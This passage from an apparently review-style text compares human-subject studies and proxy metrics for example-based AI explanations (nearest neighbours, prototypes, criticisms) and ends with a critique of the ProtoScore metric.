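Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, obtained a more favourable result with 26 participants. Half of them read a short profile based on census data and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000. The others worked out a person's profession from an online biography.

Participants first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with an AI's predictions and explanations. Half of the explanations were feature scores. The other half showed the two most similar training cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. Participants had to think aloud while using the explanations.

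| Task | Alone | AI with feature scores | AI with two neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI was right in 62.5% of the cases, so people shown neighbours did better than either the AI or people working alone. They also did more than copy the nearest neighbour's true answer, since copying would have been right only 63% of the time for income and 60% for profession.

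The detailed results suggest that neighbours helped participants catch the AI's mistakes mainly when the AI had also been wrong about those similar cases. Participants saw neighbours alongside 78 wrong predictions. In 23 of these cases, the AI had been wrong about both neighbours, and participants gave the right answer in 20. In the other 55 cases, they gave the right answer only 14 times.

Chen and colleagues describe their statistical analysis as exploratory. Each task had only 13 participants, and most of the 26 had considerable experience with machine learning. The experiment had no condition in which people saw the AI's predictions without explanations, so some of the improvement over working alone may come from the predictions themselves.

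Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested examples that are closer to prototypes. Their 98 participants had no prior knowledge of Kannada, an Indian script, and judged whether a network had correctly classified digits written in it. Half of the 36 classifications were wrong.

One group saw each digit's three nearest neighbours in the class the network had predicted, while the other saw three typical members of that class. To find the typical members, Ford and Keane built an image for each class from the median value of every pixel, then looked for training images that resembled it in the regions most important for recognizing the class. The published ranking formula depends on the predicted class but not on the digit being classified, so in this respect the examples resemble prototypes more than neighbours.

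| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments about the network | 65% | 70% |
| Correctness rating of the network's mistakes (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Correctness rating of its right answers (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Seconds per digit | 15.68 | 12.93 |

Typical examples helped people notice the network's mistakes without making them more suspicious of its correct answers. If the network misreads a 4 as a 1, the nearest neighbours are the 1s that look most like that 4, so typical 1s make the mismatch easier to see. This is some of the most direct evidence for prototypes, but it comes from a single dataset and lacks a comparison with people who saw no examples.

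### Why the results differ

Earlier studies also disagree, including three that Casolin and colleagues cite. Humer and colleagues found that examples helped people identify incorrect advice about images. Du and colleagues found no significant difference between examples and feature scores in how often people accepted clinical recommendations. Wang and Yin found that feature scores, but not examples, helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones. In a bird study by Morrison and colleagues, examples that matched the AI's wrong suggestions misled even experts.

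One likely reason for the disagreement is that some examples can count against a prediction while others nearly always support it.

| Study | Examples shown | Could they count against a wrong prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | Three neighbours of a familiar digit | Rarely, because they resembled the misread digit |
| Casolin and colleagues | Two neighbours of a bird, without labels | Rarely, because for 10 of the 12 images both belonged to the suggested species |
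| Chen and colleagues | Two neighbours with the AI's predictions and the true answers | Yes, by showing that the AI had failed on similar cases |
| Ford and Keane | Three typical members of the predicted class | Yes, by looking unlike the digit |

This explanation also fits Wang and Yin's result. Chen and colleagues point out that Wang and Yin showed only examples that their model had classified correctly, so participants could not see it fail on similar cases. Casolin and colleagues left out the labels to make a fair comparison with the pixel maps, which did not contain that information. Their result therefore reflects the effect of the similar images alone, while Chen and colleagues' result also includes the effect of the labels.

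Results also depend on what neighbours are compared with. Chen and colleagues found them better than feature scores, and Casolin and colleagues found them better than pixel maps at getting people to adopt correct suggestions. But an explanation can be better than a confusing alternative and still be no better than no explanation, as Casolin and colleagues found for overall accuracy.

How much examples help may also depend on what participants already know. People who can read digits don't need examples to recognize a misread 6, while people who don't know Kannada have little else to rely on. Chen and colleagues report that the five participants who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with neighbours, and take this as a sign that examples help people who know little about the task. However, people selected for low scores tend to do better the next time anyway.

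Casolin and colleagues suggest that thinking aloud may have made Chen and colleagues' participants study the examples more carefully than people normally would. Casolin's own participants did not have to think aloud. None of the four studies varied all these factors in one experiment. A simple next step would be to show the same neighbours with and without their labels.

All of these later experiments used neighbours or typical examples, and none used criticisms. Their results may not carry over to MMD-critic, because neighbours are specific to each case, while its prototypes and criticisms are the same for every case. Chen and colleagues' findings suggest that criticisms could be shown with the model's prediction and the true label beside each one, so that users could see whether the model fails on unusual cases. This would help with a particular decision only if the case resembled one of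 the criticisms. Nobody appears to have tested this way of presenting criticisms.

### Measures used in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use substitute measures. One is the accuracy of a nearest-prototype classifier. Another is similarity to people's own explanations. To measure this, Delaney and colleagues compared people's and algorithms' edits of misclassified images with MMD-critic's prototypes, and found that people's edits were closer to the prototypes. Ford and Keane cite this finding as support for showing typical examples. It suggests that people naturally think of typical cases when they explain a mistake, but not that seeing prototypes helps them find mistakes.

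Researchers often check automatic measures against people's ratings. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automatic metrics with ratings from 167 participants, who scored counterfactuals on five scales, including satisfaction. But ratings are not a reliable guide to usefulness either. In Chen and colleagues' study, 11 of the 26 participants preferred feature scores, but seven of those 11 made better decisions with neighbours. Ford and Keane's typical examples helped people catch more mistakes, but people did not rate them as more helpful than ordinary neighbours. A metric that predicts satisfaction may therefore not predict whether people make better decisions.

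*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests AI models as substitutes for human participants. In one task, the model plays someone with some technical knowledge of machine learning. It receives a census record, another AI's prediction and the record's two nearest neighbours, and has to decide what the true label is. For a different task, the paper compares the models' results with how three conditions ranked when people did the task. Such checks require human results, and for criticisms the only ones available seem to be those of the 2016 pilot, which are too uncertain to show whether a simulated participant behaves like a real one.

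The most detailed substitute for testing prototypes with people is ProtoScore, which Monke and colleagues developed for networks that learn their own prototypes. It averages nine equally weighted scores, each between 0 and 1. The scores measure, for example, whether the network gives a data point and its prototype the same label, whether small changes to the input lead to a different prototype, and how many clusters in the data have a prototype near their centre.

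An average score can hide a serious weakness. On a dataset of heartbeat recordings, one network scored a perfect 1 for matching labels but 0 for covering the clusters, because none of its prototypes was close enough to a cluster's centre. Its overall score was still 0.59. Monke and colleagues warn about this and advise users to look at the individual scores.

Some of the scores concern people but don't involve any. ProtoScore estimates how hard the prototypes are to understand from how well they fit into separate clusters, a calculation that Monke and colleagues say user studies should complement. It judges whether there are too many prototypes to take in with the formula

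exp(−0.08(M − 1)),

where M is the number of prototypes. Monke and colleagues chose the constant so that ten prototypes would score about 0.5, not from evidence about how many examples people can use.

ProtoScore doesn't measure whether an explanation suits its users' needs and expertise or whether it agrees with what they already know, because measuring these properties requires people. Monke and colleagues intend the scores to help researchers choose which explanations to test in user studies, though they suggest that such metrics may eventually replace some human assessments.

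The framework has no score for criticisms. If someone added six criticisms to four prototypes and counted them all as prototypes, the score for the number of examples would fall from 0.79 to 0.49. No other score would reward the criticisms for showing people what the prototypes missed.
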